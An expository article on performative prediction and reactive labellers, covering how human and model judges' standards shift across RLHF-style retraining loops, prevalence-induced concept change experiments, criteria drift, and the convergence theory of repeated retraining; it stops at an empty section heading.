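# Learning from Judges Whose Labels Depend on Past Queries: Performative Prediction, Reactive Oracles and the Legitimacy of the Learned Standard

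## Judges whose answers depend on what they were asked before

Machine-learning systems often learn what they may do from a judge, which can be a person, a group of people or another model that labels examples as allowed or forbidden. The system then extends those labels to unlabelled cases. Most of the theory behind this practice assumes that the judge's standard, the rule for sorting cases, exists before the first question and stays fixed during questioning. Several lines of research drop that assumption. The best developed, performative prediction, dates from 2020 and studies models whose deployment changes their later training data.

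Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A reviewer reads a few hundred of its replies. She forbids one that gives a stranger exact doses of a sedative and allows one that names only the class of drug. Engineers retrain the chatbot on her labels, and the following week she reads its new replies, which are milder. She forbids one that gives some detail about amounts. She would have allowed it in the first week, but now it is the riskiest in the batch. She may be applying her old standard more carefully, or her standard may have changed.

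Chatbot developers routinely run loops of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version, in which people labelled samples from the current model and the researchers retrained the reward model, the component that predicts human ratings, 19 more times within one training run. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a procedure with no set end point, in which developers mix fresh human comparisons with the old ones, train new models on them, and repeat. One practical reason to keep collecting labels, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, is that a reward model trained on the replies of a weak early chatbot becomes unreliable on the better replies of later versions. The people who supply the new labels may already have read many of the old outputs.

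### A filter with one parameter

In a constructed example, every draft reply is scored from 0 to 10 for how specific its instructions are, and the scores are spread evenly across that scale. A filter holds back every draft that scores above a cutoff θ. The cutoff is the filter's only *parameter*, a number that training sets; a large language model has billions, and θ then stands for all of them. The reviewer labels a random sample of drafts, including some that the filter held back, and each draft sent to her for labelling is a *query*. The *loss* on a draft is 1 if the filter's decision differs from the reviewer's judgment and 0 if they match. The *risk* is the expected loss over the drafts that arrive, which here is the share of the scale on which the two differ. If she forbids everything above 7 and the filter's cutoff is 9, the risk is 0.2. *Retraining* picks the cutoff with the lowest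 risk on her latest labels, in this case 7, and puts it into use.

If the reviewer's standard stays at 7, one round of retraining brings the risk to zero and no more is needed. Suppose instead that her standard depends on what she reads. Outside the labelling sessions she sees only the replies that pass the filter, and her own cutoff is 2 + θ/2 while a filter with cutoff θ is in service. Before there is a filter, everything passes (θ = 10), and she forbids replies above 7. The engineers set the filter to 7. Her cutoff then drops to 5.5, so the filter that matched her cutoff when it was set now has a risk of 0.15. They retrain to 5.5, and her cutoff moves to 4.75. The disagreement halves with every round, and both cutoffs approach 4.

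The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the general notation. A *distribution map* D takes the deployed parameters θ to the resulting distribution of cases and labels. The loss of model θ on a case with its label, together written z, is ℓ(z; θ). The risk of θ on the data that results from deploying another model θ′ is the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z is drawn from D(θ′). Each retraining step sets θₜ₊₁ to the model with the lowest risk on D(θₜ). In the example, D(θ) is the even spread of drafts, with labels that switch from allowed to forbidden at 2 + θ/2.

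### Putting the history into the label

The assumption that this reviewer violates appears openly in the literature. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual premises of active learning, in which the learner picks the cases it wants labelled. Among them are that every case has a single true label and that the judge, or oracle, returns it without noise. A looser version allows noise. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), the judge compares two replies to a prompt, and the probability of each verdict depends only on the prompt and the two replies. The chatbot changes from batch to batch, but these probabilities stay the same for a given prompt and pair of replies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that developers typically showed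 crowdworkers fresh models every week, but its own analysis draws every verdict from one fixed formula.

In symbols, the usual assumption is

yₜ ~ P(· | xₜ),

which means that the label y at step t comes from a distribution that depends on the case x, with any noise already inside P. The replacement is

yₜ ~ P(· | xₜ, Hₜ), where Hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁; θ₁, …, θₜ).

The history H consists of the earlier queries, the judge's labels for them, and every model deployed so far. A judge is *reactive* if two histories lead to different label probabilities for at least one case.

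The closest published setting is in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), where the case and its label at step t come from a distribution that may depend in any way on all the models deployed up to then. Its example is a music platform, where a listener's behaviour reflects all past recommendations. Basic performative prediction is narrower. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. The reviewer with the cutoff 2 + θ/2 fits this narrower setting, because the cutoff depends only on the current θ.

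H should include earlier labels separately because people respond to those too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a fixed language model's outputs as good or bad. One practitioner reported having twice graded an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

A model this general fits any sequence of labels, because a judge labels a case at one point in one history and nobody sees what she would have answered after a different one. Useful results require restrictions on how H may act, or experiments that give the same case to judges with different histories.

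### Three ways for history to reach the label

The learner and the deployed model influence which cases the judge sees. Part of this influence leaves the judge unchanged. A milder chatbot, for example, alters the mix of replies but not the label that any particular reply would get. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such a change in the mix a covariate shift and reserve "concept shift" for a change in the link between cases and outcomes. In their example, a hospital triage model alters which patients turn up without changing the relation between symptoms and illness. The selection of cases makes a judge reactive only when earlier cases change the label of a later one. This happened in the study by Shankar and colleagues, where five of the nine practitioners wanted to add a criterion after seeing a type of bad output they had not thought of.

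A judge's answers can also depend on what the judge sees of the model's own work, such as its prediction for the case or its usual level of performance. The same five practitioners reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better. When the task was to extract named entities from tweets, two of them at first failed any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. If a prediction shown beside the case influences the judge, hiding it should remove the effect. When the case is itself a model output, as it was here, the effect of seeing the model's work is confounded with the effect of which cases were selected. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to show the same output among different sets of other cases.

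The judge's standard may also move and stay moved after the exposure ends. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, write down a rule for this. A vector w represents the users' taste and a vector φ(x) the features of an item, and an item scores higher the more closely the two point the same way. Users pick one of K items, with high scorers more likely to win, and the developers retrain the generator on the picks. Taste then follows the generator:

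wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + β φ̄ₜ₊₁,

where φ̄ₜ₊₁ is the average feature vector of the new model's output and β, above 0 and at most 1, is the speed of adaptation. With β at 0.1 and a generator that holds still, ten rounds close about 65 per cent of the distance between the users' taste and the generator's average output, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The rule is a modelling assumption, and the true size of β for human judges is a separate, empirical matter.

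Temporary and lasting influences on a judge are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants wrote criteria in advance, then adapted and expanded them after seeing outputs. The study doesn't establish how much of this was lasting drift in their standards and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. Retesting participants later on neutral material would help, because only a lasting change should still show up.

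### Judges who change their answers for other reasons

A judge can give the same case two different labels without reacting to the learner. It helps to imagine rerunning the whole process with other questions and models.

A noisy judge's answers would vary as much in the rerun as they did before. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variation to expect. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with sixty pairs in a session and six of the pairs repeated twice in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their response to a repeated pair some 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when many considerations conflicted. A simple model was also fitted to each person's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less that person's models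 agreed, which noise alone does not explain. Since everyone answered the same kind of questionnaire, it is hard to say whether the questions or the passage of time caused the change. Answering three hundred such questions also tires people, and a judge whose answers change because earlier queries tired her is reactive under the definition above, so calling a judge reactive is not praise.

A judge who drifts for outside reasons would have changed in the same way whatever the learner had asked. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises alignment methods for adopting a static target and missing changes in users and in society. A clearer case is a model used as a judge that its provider updates without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) detects such updates with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the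 anchors stay the same when the product under evaluation changes, a shift in their scores points to the judge. The method correctly identified one real version change in all 60 runs.

Li argues that drift in the product can never affect the anchors' scores. That is reasonable for a model that scores every item afresh, but a human reviewer remembers earlier items. If a milder chatbot has made her stricter, she will also be stricter on the anchors, and the method will correctly detect that she changed but cannot identify the chatbot as the cause. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applied a similar method to people, using control ideas that raters scored in two waves, and has the same limit. Separating reaction from outside drift requires judges who label the same anchors on the same dates after seeing different models.

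A strategic judge chooses labels for their effect on the learner. Suppose the medicines reviewer privately tolerates replies up to 6 and expects the engineers to set the filter halfway between her cutoff and the marketing department's 8. She forbids everything above 4, and the engineers set the filter at 6. Her labels may change with the filter in use even though her standard stays the same. Fybish and Susnjak describe a different problem, in which a patient distorts the case by exaggerating symptoms to obtain follow-up care. The reviewer distorts the labels themselves, and the learner has no other evidence of her standard.

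Finally, a judge may have the facts wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language-model answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, however doubtful the references were. Suppose the reviewer allows a risky reply because it cites three clinical guidelines, then learns that the guidelines do not exist. If she now forbids the reply, it had misled her, but her standard did not change. If she still allows it, references as such have become part of her standard. An invented citation is easy to check, but on matters that the judge cannot verify herself, it may take a long time to tell whether she was misled or her standard changed.

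### What settling could mean

Nobody chose the cutoff of 4 in the constructed example. The reviewer began by forbidding replies above 7, the engineers fitted her labels faithfully each time, and together they moved toward that much stricter rule. This raises the question of which definition of a settled outcome fits such a judge. One candidate is performative stability, which means that retraining returns the model already in use. This property is weak, since Farina and Perdomo note worst-case examples in which the stable model has the highest error of all when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. A judge with a memory may also never settle. Shankar and colleagues doubted that their participants' criteria, which kept adapting to the outputs, would have settled with more time. They compared this to courts of law, where standards stay open as new cases arrive.

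The other question is what settling shows about the standard. Agreement at 4 is equally consistent with a reviewer who learned to notice dangers she had missed at 7 and one who has forgotten what an ordinary frank answer looks like. The risk is zero either way. Real evaluations face the same ambiguity. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers clearly preferred models from the repeated loop to models trained without it. This is evidence of improvement by a standard independent of the loop only if the loop had not changed the crowdworkers' taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar point from decision models in which the system can change a person's values. Once values can change, the target of alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of the evolving preferences should count. That decision bears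 on the legitimacy of the learned standard, meaning its claim to authority over the learner, in a way that the judge's present agreement does not.

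## Experimental evidence that judges respond to earlier cases

The reviewer in the constructed example became stricter as the riskiest replies disappeared from what she read. Psychologists have produced the same shift in laboratories, where they control what each judge sees. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments in which people judged whether each item in a long series belonged to a category. In most of the experiments, the researchers made clear members of the category rare partway through for some participants, who then began to include borderline items they had left out before.

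### Rarer cases, wider categories

The last of the seven experiments comes closest to labelling cases as forbidden. Eighty-four Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Online raters had scored the proposals in advance, which let the researchers sort them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching when it actually causes it, and record their reaction. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share fell in steps after the first 96 proposals, to about 4 per cent of the last 72. By the end, the second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the beginning, while the first group rejected them about as often as before. Both groups read the same number of proposals, so fatigue alone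 cannot explain the difference.

Other experiments in the series used simpler material. In one, 21 students sorted 1,000 dots into blue and not blue. For about half of them, the share of dots from the blue half of a purple-to-blue scale fell from 50 to 6 per cent. These students called the same middle shades blue more often late in the session than early on. Another 48 students judged computer-generated faces, and those who saw threatening faces become rare started to count milder ones as threats.

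Telling students in advance that blue dots would become less common did little to prevent the shift. In a further experiment with 91 students, the researchers told some of them to give a repeated dot the same answer as before, and offered some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. On the scale of the researchers' regression, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller with the instruction and bonus than with no instruction, and about 27 per cent larger with the instruction alone. A company therefore can't rely on telling its reviewers to keep their standard the same.

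Two of the dot experiments are relevant to how a model of such a judge should treat history. One, with 37 students, compared a sudden drop in the share of blue dots with a gradual one and found no significant difference in the shift. That fits a judge who responds to the current mix of cases, like the reviewer with the cutoff 2 + θ/2, although with groups this small the experiment could have missed a modest difference. In the other, the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent, and participants' category of blue shrank. No participant saw the share fall and then rise again, so the experiments don't show whether a judge's boundary returns to where it started. The published results are response curves and regression terms, which don't provide a value to replace the one-half in the reviewer's rule.

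One explanation is that people judge items relative to one another. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss range-frequency theory, in which a judgment combines an item's position between the observed extremes with its rank among the items around it. When unethical proposals become rare, an ambiguous one moves up in rank. As support, they cite a later experiment by Levari, who extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, which weakened or removed the effect. A filter makes risky replies rarer and also cuts off the top of the range, so on this theory it should shift a reviewer's judgments more than a change in frequency alone would. However, Albrecht and Spektor also cite experiments in which the shift appeared in judgments of women's body size but not of men's, which a purely statistical mechanism would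 not predict.

### Feedback reverses the direction

Research on tasks such as baggage screening had long found the opposite pattern. When weapons are rare, screeners miss more of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that feedback explains the conflict. Online participants sorted purple and blue dots in two runs of 600. In each run, the share of dots from the blue half of the colour range dropped from 50 to 10 per cent after the first 200. In one run, participants learned after every answer whether it was right. Across the 51 people analysed, the category "blue" widened in the run without feedback and narrowed in the run with it.

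The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying yes less often, and compensate by saying it more. People with feedback also notice that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, and so they say yes less.

These experiments had a right answer because the researchers had divided the colour scale at its midpoint. A judge who is supposed to supply the standard has no right answer to be checked against, so her situation resembles the run without feedback. But if a labelling tool shows her where the model disagrees with her, or scores her on agreement with colleagues, she may treat this as feedback, and it could push her standard in the other direction. Lyu and colleagues did not test such feedback.

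Albrecht and Spektor's results do show that an influence on judgments can outlast its cause. In a second experiment, 48 people judged shapes on a scale from bumpy to rounded. Those who began with the feedback run did not widen the category in the later run without feedback. Their answers resembled those they gave at the end of the feedback run, when the target shapes were rare. This carry-over lasted through another 600 judgments, which is still a short time. Albrecht and Spektor say it is unclear whether rarity itself changes a category permanently.

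### Earlier answers that pull later ones

In Levari's experiments, judgments of borderline cases shifted away from the surrounding cases, so an ambiguous proposal looked worse among harmless ones. A judge's first answers can also pull later ones towards them. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed this for prices. Business students were asked whether they would buy products such as wine and computer accessories at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more, depending on the product, than students with lower numbers. Although an arbitrary number had influenced how much they offered, their answers were consistent with one another, and nearly all of them ranked similar products sensibly, offering more for the better of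 two wines.

If labels behave like prices, the medicines reviewer may reliably rank replies from mild to dangerous while her cutoff depends on the first few she happened to read. Checking whether her labels agree with one another would not reveal this. The practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study who marked outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades made the same problem harder to detect.

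Moral judgments depend on order too. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. One pair of cases involved saving five people from a runaway vehicle, either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two actions alike. The order effects were similar in size across all three groups. Order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. If a learner asks a judge for her principles because they might be more stable than her verdicts, those principles may therefore have been shaped by the same sequence of cases.

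### Criteria that come from the outputs

The experiments with dots and prices measure where people draw a line along one dimension. When people grade a language model's outputs, the criteria themselves also change. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, because people need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade. In their study, nine practitioners had up to 40 minutes with a set of 100 outputs. Two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this very useful. A participant who had started with criteria said the software should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing them. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, so a file of final labels can hide how much a judge's standard changed. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group that graded different outputs, so it does not measure the size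 of the drift.

In 2014, Kulesza and colleagues described this problem, which they called concept evolution, in people who label data for machine learning. Their tool let people sort items within a category into their own groups and revise those groups as they worked. People labelled more consistently with it than with conventional labelling. Greater consistency helps the learner, but the concept a person settles on can still depend on which items they saw.

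Criteria drift may instead be only a reaction to the particular outputs people see, and *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* could not rule this out. Its ten experts, dietitians and mathematics teachers, wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any outputs. After reading three outputs per task, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8. Both the experts and ten lay users shifted their criteria towards features that the outputs happened to contain, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The researchers ask whether this resembles overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data and generalises badly.

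Results from five language models in the same study show that this reading could explain much of the change. Each model wrote criteria from the prompt, then received those criteria with the three outputs and revised them, adding new criteria based on what the outputs contained. Nobody retrained the models between the two steps, so their revisions can only have been a response to the text they were given. Convergence of this kind, in people as well as models, is therefore weak evidence that a standard has changed permanently. Unlike the models, however, the people often added criteria about what was missing or wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output had recommended them, while the models' revisions did not exclude them. Some human revisions thus came from knowledge that the experts already had but had not yet written down.

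More recent tools are designed so that users develop their criteria from the model's outputs. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners correct a language model's scores for material such as résumés and essays. Most worked out their criteria gradually while looking at the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers then built Attune, a system that compares records with one another, derives criteria from the comparisons and lets the user edit them. Eight experts from fields such as law and healthcare tried it and quickly came to trust the derived criteria. This saves work, but the expert's standard may then come partly from the model whose scores she is supposed to check.

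It is hard to tell whether criteria drawn from outputs are better or worse without an independent answer. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used reference solutions to spreadsheet tasks for this purpose. Its system has language models attempt a task, compares the attempts, and revises the rubric (a written list of grading criteria) where the rubric overlooks an error or penalises a valid alternative. With the same model as grader, 29.5 per cent of 312 wrong outputs passed under the system's rubrics, compared with 42.6 per cent under rubrics that a model wrote from only the task and the original spreadsheet. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of looking at attempts, because the system could also see how the reference solution differed from the original spreadsheet.

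A narrower result from the same work is more informative about drift. Attempts by three different models led to revisions on 20 tasks where a single attempt had led to none. Software agents reviewed 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 regressions. Some of the regressions accepted a mistake that all three models had made. In 11 of the 19 cases the reference solution was itself wrong, so some of the departures from it were corrections. A human judge's criteria may drift in the same mixed way, and where she is the only authority, there is no reference solution to help distinguish corrections from mistakes she has come to accept.

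### Views that change while writing with a model

A model can also influence people who are not grading it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 participants to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language-model assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later attitude survey.

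The history H may need to include conversations that a reviewer never labels, because a reviewer who uses the chatbot at work may absorb some of its views on what is acceptable. The experiment provides little evidence of how long such a change lasts, since the survey immediately followed the writing task. It does suggest that the content of a model's outputs can influence a judge separately from the mix of mild and risky cases.

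### Language models as judges

When a language model does the labelling, the people who set it up partly control whether its labels depend on earlier cases. Shankar and colleagues cite findings that models asked to pick the best of several answers can favour one because of its position in the list, but this is an effect of order within one query. If every case goes to the model in a fresh conversation, earlier cases can affect the label only if someone carries them over. Two of the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to do this by adding outputs they had already graded to the grading model's prompt as examples. Any drift in those grades would then affect the model's labels.

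Scoring each case separately can produce inconsistent scores. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave two simulated casualties the highest severity score, 4 out of 4, although clinicians had rated one of them 2. Attune addresses such inconsistencies by comparing records, but this makes a record's score depend on the others in the batch. That is reasonable for deciding the order of treatment, since priority depends on who else is waiting. Levari and colleagues distinguish standards that should shift with the available cases from those that should not. Which bananas count as ripe should depend on the other bananas available, but what counts as a felony should not depend on how many serious crimes occur. A rule against giving strangers exact doses of a sedative seems closer to the definition of a felony.

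There is little evidence on whether a machine judge that sees earlier cases shifts in the same direction as people. Albrecht and Spektor tested a small recurrent neural network, a type of model that carries information from one input to the next. They trained it on 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with labels that switched at around 0.5, and made high numbers rare in the second half of the series. The network shifted in the opposite direction from Levari's participants. On a test set in which about one number in six was high, it recognised 61 per cent of the high numbers and practically all of the low ones. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence may not be enough to produce the human effect. However, the network learned from labels the researchers supplied, so it is more like the people in Lyu's experiments who received feedback, and they also became reluctant to name the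 rare category. A large language model is a very different system, so this result does not show which way its labels would move.

### One judge over several rounds

None of these experiments follows a judge while a model is repeatedly retrained on her labels. In Levari's, any shift to milder cases followed a schedule fixed in advance, so it did not depend on how many proposals a student rejected. Levari and colleagues suspect that such feedback exists outside the laboratory, where people who work to reduce a problem judge each new instance in "the decreasingly problematic context that they themselves have brought about".

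The grading studies come closer to a feedback loop, but they end early. Only three of the nine practitioners in Shankar's study either started a second pass over their criteria or stopped because they were satisfied or tired, and nobody put the resulting checks into use. Chopra's 12 participants did work with a responsive system, which rewrote its scoring instructions and rescored all the records after each request. But the sessions allowed only 25 minutes for this, the records stayed the same, and one participant saw the scores change although the instructions had not. A judge who sees such changes is reacting to the system's randomness as well as to the effects of her own corrections.

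A fuller experiment would retrain a separate model on each judge's labels for several rounds and show her the new outputs each time, while a second group labelled outputs from a model that never changed. Both groups would label the same anchor items after every round and take a retest some weeks later. This would measure how far a judge's standard moves when the model changes by a given amount, and how much of that movement lasts.

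## Performative stability, or standards that survive retraining

According to the main theorem about retraining, repeated retraining settles on a single model if the judge's standard moves little enough when the model changes. New labels then give no reason to replace that model. Decades earlier, economists and sociologists studied a simpler form of the problem, in which people read a forecast before the event it predicts.

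### Forecasts that come true after people read them

Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts. He thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changes the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he illustrated it with a fictitious bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is failing and ruin it by withdrawing their money.

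In 1954, two papers replied to this pessimism by arguing that some public forecast can still come true. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share she receives once voters have read it. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At a forecast of 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it cannot be higher. If R is continuous, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ must therefore be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1.

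Suppose some voters desert whoever seems to be winning, so that a candidate forecast to get a share ŷ of the vote actually gets R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ. If a pollster announces 60 per cent, the candidate will get 50 per cent, but a forecast of 53.3 per cent will turn out to be right.

The argument depends on continuity, which is an idealisation because a finite number of voters can only change the result in steps. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it.

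### The definition of a stable model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020, brought the question into machine learning. With D as the distribution map, a model θ* is *performatively stable* if

θ* ∈ arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

The model θ* is stable if no available model has a lower expected loss on the data that follow the deployment of θ*. Those data stay fixed during the comparison, even though deploying another model might have produced different data.

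A stable model may still make many errors, unlike a correct public forecast, which matches the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this difference to the limited set of models a learner can choose from. If the medicines filter has only one cutoff to adjust and the reviewer's judgments depend on several features of a reply, the filter's results will differ from her judgments on some replies even at the best cutoff. A cutoff is stable if no other cutoff does better on the same labels.

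Stability is easy to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it is a property of a single model, so checking it requires only the data from that model's deployment. Developers can fit a new model to those data and see whether it improves on the old one.

The check is weak when the model influences the judge, because her labels can then match the model's predictions whatever they are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. In an extreme hypothetical example, a judge forbids each case with exactly the probability that the model predicts. Her labels match any prediction on average, so every model is stable. If the model predicts one half for every case, her labels are as random as coin tosses, yet the model is perfectly calibrated because half of the cases are forbidden. Perdomo proves more generally that predictions can pass every such calibration test and still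 explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### A coin that responds to the prediction

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a biased coin. Each case has one feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and its label is 1 with probability

1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ measures how much the feature affects the label by itself, and ε measures how much the prediction adds to that effect. The model predicts a label of 1 with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between this probability and the label. To apply this to a judge, let X = 1 for replies that mention amounts and X = −1 for replies that do not, and let a label of 1 mean "forbidden". A larger θ means the model treats the two kinds of reply more differently, and the judge partly follows it.

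With squared loss, the best prediction is the true probability of the label. While θ is in service, that probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, so retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. A stable θ must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives

θ* = μ/(1 − ε).

For μ = ε = 0.2, the stable value is 0.25. Retraining from θ = 0 produces 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. The distance from 0.25 falls to a fifth of its previous value in each round.

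At θ = 0 the model predicts one half for every reply, and the judge forbids 70 per cent of those that mention amounts. At the stable point she forbids 75 per cent of them, as the model predicts. The extra five points come from the model's influence, but engineers can't detect this from labels collected at the stable point. They would need labels from a period with a different model, or with none. The stable value of θ also differs from the value that minimises performative risk, which is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

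### Why retraining converges when influence is weak

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues extends the coin's behaviour to models with many parameters. It uses the following three constants.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. For any two models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖,

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between their parameters and W is the earth mover's distance. If one pictures each distribution as a pile of earth, W is the least work, in mass times distance, that turns one pile into the other.

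The *smoothness* constant β limits how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when the data change. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most β. The *strong convexity* constant γ sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward. On fixed data, the slope grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from the best model.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

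The proof compares two possible histories. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces while θ is in service, and G(φ) the one it produces while φ is in service. On the data from φ, the slope of the average loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best model there. (If the best model lies at the edge of the allowed range, a slightly different argument gives the same result.)

Now replace these data with the data from θ and leave the model at G(φ). The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope at G(φ) can be at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. On the new data, however, the best model is G(θ), and the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from it. G(φ) therefore cannot be far from G(θ):

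γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, retraining is a *contraction*. The steps between successive models then shrink geometrically, so the models converge to a limit that retraining does not change. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

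For the coin, β and γ are both 2 and the sensitivity is 0.2, so the theorem gives a ratio of 0.2, the rate in the worked example. Convergence is much slower when the ratio is close to 1. Reducing the distance tenfold takes four rounds at a ratio of 0.5, 22 at 0.9 and 230 at 0.99, and each round requires a new deployment and new labels. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that plain retraining converges no faster than the theorem's rate in some problems, so guaranteeing a better rate for it would require further assumptions.

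They also show that older data can help. In a related framework that measures influence differently, their guarantee for plain retraining holds up to an influence of 1. Under favourable conditions, training on an equal mix of data from the last two models extends the guarantee to about 1.155, without changing which models are stable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mixed fresh comparisons with old ones, which may have brought some of the same benefit, although the theorem doesn't cover large language models.

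How often a learner deploys a new model also matters. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compare a learner that deploys after every label with one that collects many labels between deployments. Both converge if the sensitivity is below γ/β. In their experiments, deploying after every label generally worked better when the model's influence on the data was weak, and waiting worked better when it was strong.

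Strong convexity is the condition that modern models most clearly violate, since the loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of retraining without it. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let every data point y equal εθ with ε > 0, and let the loss be yθ. If θ is positive, y is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1, where the loss is lowest. This makes y negative, so the next round moves θ to 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable.

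### A simulated bank

Perdomo and colleagues also tried retraining in a simulation of a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They started from 18,357 records in a public credit dataset, 45 per cent of which were defaults. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could change three of them: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Applicants wanted a low predicted risk but incurred a penalty for changing a feature, so each of the three features shifted by −ε times its weight in the bank's model.

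The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights that made the loss strongly convex. The constant γ was 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below a limit of at most 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 qualified. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A variant that adjusts the model by one small step per round also converged at the small values, although none of the values tested met the condition the researchers had proved for it. Retraining can therefore converge even when the sensitivity ε is above the theoretical limit.

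The simulation provides little evidence about reactive judges. The researchers assumed a rule for how applicants respond, and the record of who defaulted never changed. Only the cases changed, as they would if users rewrote their questions to get past a filter while the reviewer's standard stayed the same.

### Judges who push back

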